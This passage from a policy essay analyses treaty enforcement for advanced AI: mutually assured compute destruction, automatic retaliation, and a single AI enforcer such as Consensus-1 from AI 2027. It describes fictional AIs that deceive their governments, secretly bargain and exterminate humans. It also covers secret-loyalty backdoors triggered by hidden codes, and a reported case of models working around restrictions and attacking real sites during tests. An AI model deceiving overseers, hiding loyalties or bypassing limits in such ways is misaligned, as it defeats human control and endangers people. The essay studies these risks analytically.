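How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an unrestrained race were 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could add little to the danger. If the risk were 10%, because shortages of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the stored chips could create a new danger.

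If MACD works, it removes most of the extra chips but not the published techniques, which would survive on any laptop. If the treaty collapsed, the two countries would go back to their old reserves of chips but with years of new ideas, so the race would still be faster than the one they had avoided.

### Acting in time

Davidson sees three obstacles to making MACD work. One is that violations must be detected within days, against an opponent that might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for holes in the monitoring. Kokotajlo's answer is to publish research logs as they are produced, so that rival companies and foreign governments can watch them. That is much better than monthly audits, but it works only if the logs are complete. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that by the project's own assessment, work on several essential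 parts of the monitoring has not begun or is behind schedule.

The victim then has to destroy the chips quickly. A violator could prepare by secretly disabling the code mechanism, disrupting the victim's forces and flying in troops to hold its sites. Davidson suggests forbidding each country any military presence near its own data centres. A violator could also copy its AI models home before losing the sites, which would give it a lead in the next race.

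The arrangement becomes harder to manage once a third power catches up. If half of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and the other half within reach of China, neither country could disable them all by itself. China could refuse to act, or even race alongside Europe, while the United States destroyed only the half it could reach.

Davidson worries most about whether a government would act at all. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking under nuclear deterrence could, under MACD, stop it from punishing a violation, because its own data centres would be destroyed next. He adds that the punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since a country that kept them could rebuild quickly. By the late 2030s, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against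 American limits on its exports, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying whole industries.

### A worked example

Suppose the new chips give each country a payoff of 10. A Chinese project to build superintelligence would raise China's payoff by 15 and lower the United States' by 15. If the United States destroys China's chips, China destroys America's, and both get 0.

| | The United States leaves the chips alone | The United States destroys them |
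|---|---|---|
| China keeps the deal | China 10, US 10 | China 0, US 0 |
| China breaks the deal | China 25, US −5 | China 0, US 0 |

If China breaks the deal, the United States gets −5 by doing nothing and 0 by acting, so it acts. China expects this and keeps the deal. But if China doubts that the United States will act, it may break the deal. China expects to do better by complying only if it thinks the United States is more than 60% likely to act, because a 40% chance of getting 25 by breaking the deal unpunished is worth 10, the same as complying.

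The threat also fails when the danger looks moderate. If the American government expected to lose 6 from the project instead of 15, it would do better by doing nothing (4) than by acting (0). Kokotajlo accepts this, and imagines a future American president who believes that researchers have solved the safety problem and allows an intelligence explosion. Other governments, uneasy but not frightened enough to wreck their economies, would let it happen, perhaps wrongly. He argues that the world would still be better off than today, since everyone would have had several more years to examine the evidence.

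Now suppose that the American economy depends on AI much more than China's does. America's new chips are worth 30, and China's are worth 5. If both countries lose their new chips, the United States falls behind in the wider rivalry, which is a loss of 8 for it and a gain of 8 for China.

| | The United States leaves the chips alone | The United States destroys them |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps the deal | China 5, US 30 | China 8, US −8 |
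| China breaks the deal | China 20, US 15 | China 8, US −8 |

The United States now prefers to tolerate a violation, which leaves it with 15, than to act, which leaves it with −8. It would act only against a project that threatened it with a loss of more than 38, compared with 10 in the equal case. China can therefore break the deal safely. Even without such a project, China would gain by destroying the chips of an honest United States and losing its own, since it would end up with 8 instead of 5.

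The discussion below a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, raises this possibility. An American politician who foresaw it would refuse to sign. Kokotajlo's general defence, that destruction is too damaging for anyone to use lightly, assumes that it badly damages both sides.

The reserves, however, could favour the United States. Davidson calculates that under the plan China would have 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States 35%. If both fell back on their reserves, which match their shares before the deal, China would have only a tenth as much as the United States. So China might lose less of its economy but more of its standing in AI, and each government could persuade itself that a collapse would favour the other. Negotiators could adjust the reserves to make the losses more equal, for instance by letting the more dependent country keep extra chips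 for its hospitals and power grid. But the rival could not destroy chips held in reserve, and their owner could use them to cheat.

### Disputes short of destruction

*AI 2040* gives one example of a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Such AI would be valuable but would undermine the usual safety tests. Chinese regulators approve it, and American regulators are alarmed. The US president calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

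*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a procedure for settling disputes. Dispute rules such as the World Trade Organization's are supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Two governments about to put their economies at each other's mercy would want to know how they would settle disagreements before resorting to force. The essay also doubts that they could easily agree on a procedure, since a tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

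One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include. The author would welcome a better scheme, and thinks openness and MACD would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each case. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection that governments might refuse to sign something so loose. Even a modest rule might help, such as a 60-day halt on any technique that either government challenged. Each government could then use challenges to slow the other's companies, so the treaty would have to limit the number of challenges.

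Another objection is that a dangerous AI project is harder to recognize than a missile attack. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each side knows the other can see them, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous. The critic asks how well nuclear deterrence would have worked if the only sign of an attack had been a consensus among experts notorious for disagreeing. A government that expects such confusion will also suspect that its rival might use the switch for an unrelated reason.

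Kokotajlo calls bad judgement by regulators the group's "number one concern". His answer is again openness, because a company seeking approval would face competitors with a strong incentive to point out the risks, as opposing lawyers do in court. This should help to establish what the company is doing, but people could still disagree about whether its work is dangerous until it was too late. Kokotajlo says that people who cannot accept that risk should support stopping AI development altogether.

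### Retaliation without a human decision

Davidson suggests that, as the stock of chips grew, governments could address hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detected a violation, without human approval. A violator could then no longer hope that a president would hesitate to order the strike.

The Soviet Union built something similar for nuclear war. Its Perimeter system, which went into service in 1985, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership in Moscow. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* describes how it worked:

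1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders could switch the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it could still reach the military command.
4. If there had been explosions and the command was silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers could fire special rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the missiles that had survived.

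Soviet planners considered a version without officers and rejected it. They had good reason to keep officers involved. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, thought the system made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. An automatic form of MACD would have the opposite effect on timing, because it would be meant to act before anyone had finished deliberating.

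Perimeter also had an easier task, because it only had to detect nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else, and only after losing contact with Soviet command. A treaty system would have to recognise a forbidden kind of research and stay on for years. Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it reassured Soviet leaders more than it deterred American ones. Automatic retaliation against cheating would deter only if both governments knew about it, but a government that knew the rules would study how to stay just inside them.

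If each country's system had a 1% chance per year of attacking on a false alarm, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 18%, and both countries would lose their chips whichever one attacked. If people had to approve each attack and caught nine out of ten false alarms, the risk would fall to about 2%. If they also failed to act on a third of real violations, the chance of retaliation would be 67%, still just enough to deter China in the example with equal dependence.

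The number of chips determines whether people have time to decide. By Davidson's figures, a cabinet could debate for three days in 2033 and still have most of two weeks left, but in 2040 the explosion would be over before the second day. Human control therefore requires keeping the stock of chips small, or at least slowing its growth. Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI also seems to rule out automatic bombing.

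In a mixed system, software that detected a violation could immediately withhold the codes for three days instead of triggering bombing, while the two governments decided whether to go further. A mistake would then interrupt work for three days instead of destroying an industry. The shutdown would also give the plan the mild penalty it lacks, provided the violator had not already disabled the locks. But a three-day shutdown does little enough damage that a government could use it in a trade dispute, which Kokotajlo hopes to prevent by making the penalty so destructive.

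Davidson leans towards stopping chip production instead and letting AI improve slowly through better software. A country that broke such a deal would first have to build its data centres, which takes time. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. His main reservation is that governments cannot erase knowledge of an algorithm the way they can destroy chips.

### Compared with a neutral enforcer

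A rival is poorly suited to punishing small violations. If China hid 2,000 chips, the United States would not give up its own data centres in response, and China would know that. A neutral enforcer loses nothing by acting, just as the Dutch bank that held Iran's billion dollars lost nothing when it paid American claimants. If a violation threatens a great power's independence, the rival is probably the more credible enforcer, because it has the strongest reason to act and needs nobody's permission, whereas a neutral body might give in to the violator's threats.

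A neutral enforcer can also match the penalty to the offence. It could seize part of a party's deposit for hiding chips and reserve a complete shutdown for a forbidden training run. Two rivals could agree on a similar scale of penalties, but each penalty would invite retaliation in kind, and either side could use any minor penalty as pressure over something else.

Both arrangements can punish the innocent. A rival has a motive to find guilt where there is none, especially if it depends less on the chips than the accused does. If both depend on them equally, a mistaken accusation also does the rival serious harm. A neutral enforcer has less reason to invent a charge and can hear both sides before acting. But because it loses nothing by being wrong, the parties would need some way to appeal its decisions or remove it.

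The strongest argument for MACD is that nobody can shut down both powers' chips. A spy who stole China's codes could stop only American chips, whereas one who corrupted a neutral enforcer could stop everyone's. Other countries would benefit less. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes them joining the plan as observers without a real vote, in return for data centres and a share of the wealth. In one of the AI Futures Project's exercises, the American president became a dictator and agreed with Xi to divide the world between them. The other governments tried to stop this and apparently failed. MACD could not have helped them, because only the two powers making the deal could shut down chips.

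## One AI in control of the weapons

Mutually assured compute destruction would let each government keep its own army and decide for itself when to act. A more ambitious arrangement would put both sides' weapons under one AI system that the two governments had designed together to keep the peace. No government has proposed this. The idea comes from forecasters' stories about how AI might develop, and from a short essay whose author calls it speculative.

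### Consensus-1 and its two endings

The best-known version is Consensus-1, an AI in *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). *AI 2027* is an imagined history of the next few years with two endings, and Consensus-1 appears in both. *AI 2027* offers the endings as forecasts and recommends neither.

In the "slowdown" ending, the leading American company stops relying on a model that seems to be deceiving it and builds safer ones. By July 2028 its best system, Safer-4, pursues the goals its developers intended. China's best system, DeepCent-2, only pretends to. It secretly offers to sell China out, and the two AIs come to terms:

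1. They divide the resources of space according to their relative power, so most go to Safer-4.
2. They write a peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want and hides the first bargain.
3. They design Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the terms, whatever later orders or retraining it receives.
4. They design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The two countries replace their old chips at the same pace while inspectors check.

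Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty, so China's leaders sign away their own power without knowing it. Around 2030, AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese government, and countries begin joining a world government that the United States plainly controls.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the American company keeps using the suspect model, and both countries end up with AIs with goals of their own. After an arms build-up, the AIs propose in 2029 that Consensus-1 replace them both. The public promise is that the new system will want both countries to flourish, which *AI 2027* describes as a sham. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

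In the slowdown ending, American diplomats warn the Chinese leaders that DeepCent-2 is probably disloyal, and offer to prove it if allowed to examine the model. Beijing suspects a trick and agrees only to run American-designed tests on its own computers. DeepCent-2 passes, but it may have been running security at those data centres for some time, so the result is weak evidence that it is loyal.

### Replacing the chips in step

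*AI 2027* also explains why neither country could easily gain by backing out partway through. Consensus-1 would use the chips it runs on to fight for the treaty, even against the country that owned them. Suppose each country has 100 units of military computing power, and one breaks the treaty after replacing 30 with chips that run Consensus-1. Its remaining 70 units would face those 30 and the other country's 100. A country that started out much stronger could still win at that point, as the last column shows.

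| Share replaced when a country breaks the treaty | Units for and against it, if the rivals are equal | Units for and against it, if it starts with 300 and its rival with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 against 100 | 300 against 100 |
| 20% | 80 against 120 | 240 against 160 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 210 against 190 |
| 40% | 60 against 140 | 180 against 220 |
| 50% | 50 against 150 | 150 against 250 |

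A country with three times its rival's strength could win until it had replaced a third of its chips. Once it had replaced half, no lead would be large enough for it to win, at least if strength depended only on chips. The countries could shorten the dangerous period by first replacing the chips that control their most important weapons.

The Baruch Plan failed partly because one side had to give up an advantage first. Here, each step strengthens the enforcer instead of the rival, which is an improvement. But the calculation counts Consensus-1's chips toward enforcing the treaty that people signed, and in both endings those chips also serve a bargain between AIs.

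A later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, makes the changeover slower and more painful. Factories need nearly a year to make enough of the new chips. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast cables between the remaining chips and search for hidden data centres. They gradually restart data centres once auditors can check that nobody is using them to train AI. An American AI that is loyal to its owners negotiates with two that are not. The disloyal AIs would probably lose a war, but they get three-quarters of space because the loyal one wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather take a small share than risk everything. An AI that cares about human lives may therefore be a weak negotiator against one that does not.

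These stories are fictional, so they are not evidence that AIs would behave this way, but they describe a problem that any real version would face. If officials need help from their own AI systems to understand the enforcer's design, they have to trust those systems' account of what they are signing.

### Would rivals give up their weapons?

The essay *Freeing Thucydides* argues that rivals might want such an enforcer even if nobody tricked them into it. An AI that held the weapons and followed fixed rules would solve the commitment problem, and both sides could stop paying for armies. Rivals would then prefer to hand over their arms permanently in return for the best terms they could get. The essay predicts that small agreements would quickly grow into comprehensive ones.

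Solving the commitment problem would not prevent wars caused by secrets and bluffing. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 5 by fighting, whoever won. If each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects 55 from war and will not settle for less. Their demands add up to 110, so no settlement is possible, however reliable the enforcer. An AI that examined both arsenals in confidence might persuade them that the odds were even. Each would then accept 45, leaving 10 to bargain over. The enforcer proposed in the essay would handle secrets this way, but each government would have to reveal its best weapons before it knew the terms.

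Some things that governments fight over are also hard to divide. Few governments would let a lottery decide who ruled Taiwan, although the essay suggests that even sides with completely opposed goals would prefer a weighted lottery to a damaging fight.

The author says that the AIs must be able to construct the deal and that people must trust them. The first condition is difficult to meet because a government can read every number in an AI model without being able to predict what the model will do. One side could also sabotage a system that both helped train. The author replies that checks only have to be good enough. AIs could train a successor together, inspect each other and keep the new model in joint custody. The author guesses, without much confidence, that this would work. It would reassure a government only if the AI inspecting on its behalf was honest, and in *AI 2027* China's AI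 was dishonest.

Current models don't offer much reassurance. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In an assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic replayed one case with stronger signs that it wasn't a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely, but it attacked anyway. The company called the misbehaviour narrow because the models were always trying to solve their assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed what they had done. But even an AI with no interest in power would be dangerous in charge of missiles if it treated a treaty's limits as obstacles to finishing a task.

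On the second condition, the essay points out that people only have to prefer the AI to the alternative, not trust it completely. A government that saw a 30% chance of losing everything to its rival should accept an enforcer it saw as having a 10% chance of betraying it, if it considered the two disasters equally bad. But many would consider betrayal worse, because an enforcer that turned on one country would probably turn on all of them.

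The argument's boldest claim is that rivals would disarm permanently. A rising power has a reason to wait, because a settlement made today would reflect today's balance of power. Suppose China had 30% of the two rivals' combined military power and expected to have 50% in ten years. It would refuse a settlement that fixed its share at 30%. An enforcer could guarantee that China's share would rise to 50% on a fixed schedule, which the United States could not credibly promise by itself. But both sides would have to agree on the forecast. If the United States expected China's share to stay at 30%, no schedule would suit them both.

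A reader of the essay objected that rising stakes could cause a war before any deal is reached. The author concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that it also increases the pressure to negotiate. Much depends on how long the enforcer takes to build. Suppose a government values attacking now at 40, a completed settlement at 50, and its rival gaining a decisive lead while the factories are still making chips at zero. It should wait only if it thinks the settlement is more than 80% likely to take effect in time. Shutting down existing chips would improve those odds, but the rivals would have to agree to the shutdown and verify it without the enforcer.

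### When an enforcer becomes a singleton

If one AI held everybody's weapons, the world might be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In Bostrom's account, the agency has two main powers: it could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton.

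Suppose a treaty gives an AI all the strategic weapons but only the job of stopping the parties from attacking each other. To do that, it would need something close to the first power. A state that secretly built new missiles could attack its neighbour or the AI itself, so the AI would have to find and stop all such projects.

The second power would partly follow. If two states claimed the same island and both landed troops, the AI would have to decide who owned it to know which of them to stop. After enough such decisions, it would in effect be allocating territory. It would also need electricity, repairs and new chips. If the parties stopped paying for these, it would have to either fail at its job or force them to pay, which would be a kind of tax.

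The treaty would limit what the AI was allowed to do with its weapons, but the AI would be able to do far more with them. Bostrom allowed for a restrained singleton that only guaranteed security or performed a few other basic tasks, and that people would hardly notice. He also warned against assuming that every singleton would try to expand its powers, as human bureaucracies often do. But a restrained agency would still count as a singleton under his definition, which depends on what the agency is able to do.

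The parties to the treaty could keep some of their own forces, so that the enforcer would not have sole control of the weapons. For example, three states might each keep 30 units of military strength.

| AI's strength | Whom it could defeat | Who could remove it by force |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Any one state | Any two states together |
| 70 | Any two states together | Only all three together |
| 100 | All three together | Nobody |

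Only the last AI is clearly a singleton. If the AI's strength were 40, two states could defeat it and then divide the third between them. At 70, it would protect each state from the other two, but all three together could still remove it. This middle position would be hard to maintain. The AI might grow stronger as it designed better weapons, and it could avoid removal by winning over a single state. The states would also have to keep paying for armies, so they would lose much of the saving that *Freeing Thucydides* expects from disarmament.

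Bostrom thought a singleton could end arms races and other problems that independent states cannot solve, and considered it more likely than not that one would eventually form. His main worry was that it might be a bad one. When a single country is badly governed, its people can emigrate, and other countries can overtake it, invade it or set a better example. None of this could happen if the whole world had one bad government.

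### A treaty that nobody can leave

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AI and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its original goals for at least millions of years.

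Human institutions change when leaders die, foreigners invade, subjects rebel or new technology favours different values. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and gave his monuments names meaning they would last for ever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and many of the monuments were torn down. An AI institution would not age, and it could keep copies of itself in many places. Error-correcting codes, which let computers detect and repair damaged data, could preserve its instructions exactly. If a new situation made those instructions unclear, it could consult a fresh copy of the original AI or take a majority vote among several copies.

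Finnveden and colleagues are most confident in their claims about preserving instructions and defending against rivals. They are less certain that anyone could build AI systems that faithfully pursue the intended goals and keep doing so, and they say nobody yet knows how. They also suggest, as *Freeing Thucydides* later did, that countries could design an AI around a compromise and give it the military power to enforce that compromise.

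This durability would make the enforcer's promises believable, but it would also preserve the drafters' mistakes. An enforcer built in 1900 to protect that year's borders would have kept most of Africa under European rule. North Korea could expel its inspectors and Iran could stop refilling its account, but a country that wanted to leave a treaty enforced by Consensus-1 would have no weapons to back up its decision.

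The treaty could include a way for the parties to change its rules. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that resist all changes except those made through approved means, such as democratic votes. A treaty might let the parties amend it unanimously, but the AI would then have to decide which government spoke for a country after a coup or a disputed election. An expiry date would be simpler, but if every country was to get its weapons back after 30 years, each would worry about who would be ready to use them first and would start preparing well before then.

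### Secret loyalties

An enforcer could also serve someone other than the treaty's parties. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to obey the law while advancing a small group's interests. The head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to build the next model to be secretly loyal to him. That model would pass the loyalty to its successors, until one of them was running military robots. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

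Testing may not reveal such a loyalty. If the system changes its behaviour only when it receives a long secret code, testers who don't know the code could watch it for years and see nothing wrong.

In an ordinary coup, the plotters need to win over part of one country's army. *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other forces stayed out. People who secretly made a treaty-enforcing AI loyal to themselves would gain control of the weapons of every country that had joined the treaty, and no other force would be left to intervene.

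Forethought's report recommends auditing models, their training data and the code that trains them. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Putting one AI in control of all the weapons would do the opposite. The parties could instead build five separate systems and require three of them to agree before any weapon fired. If each system independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be only about 0.1%. But if developers had built all five from the same earlier model, a loyalty hidden in that model could pass to all of them, and the chance would be back near 5%.

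Leaders might not even need to hide an AI's loyalty to them. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AIs are loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make the result permanent. The governments best placed to approve an enforcer could also most easily design it to serve themselves.

### Who would agree to this

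Four nuclear powers have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Russia joined neither statement. Trump and Xi's November 2026 agreement on military AI is broader, since it also covers major strikes with other weapons. These pledges rule out an AI that could decide to fire, but they are political promises, so a later leader could drop them.

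The two countries' talks on AI are far more modest. Before a meeting in September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged them to discuss the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and said nobody should expect a treaty. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended exchanging technical practices and advised against anything like an arms control deal. Officials in both countries worry about systems whose operators cannot predict or control them, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. That fear gives the two countries a reason to cooperate, but it also makes them unlikely to put an AI in charge of their weapons.

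The American government has also objected to much weaker outside influence over its military AI. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and the company refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Government lawyers argued that the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" because of its views (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

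On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. In August a federal judge in California had ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree.

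Anthropic is an American company that wanted two limits on how the military used its product. A treaty enforcer would contain work by Chinese engineers and be designed to disobey the American president in some circumstances. Government lawyers in the California case called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", which would be at least as true of Consensus-1. A government that follows the appeals court's reasoning would find it very hard to accept such a system. China's government, which suspected a hidden switch in Nvidia's chips, would probably be just as wary.

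*Freeing Thucydides* replies that the step may seem much smaller by the time anyone has to take it. Armed forces are likely to automate for their own reasons. If AI systems already aim the missiles, guard the bases and advise the president, a treaty would replace one AI with another. Systems that leaders already trusted would negotiate the deal and explain why it was better than the alternative. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, American commanders overcome their discomfort about removing humans from military decisions because they believe China is building terrifying new weapons.

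The dispute with Anthropic partly supports this reply. The government objected to limits on autonomous weapons, and Axios reported that it was looking for ways to use the company's most powerful model even as it defended the designation in court. A useful enough system may overcome much distrust. But the government wanted military AI that it alone controlled, and automating the armed forces would not make it more willing to share control with a rival.

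Automation would also remove a safeguard. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. If governments replaced their soldiers with machines and a treaty AI then turned out to be disloyal, few people would be able to take the weapons back.
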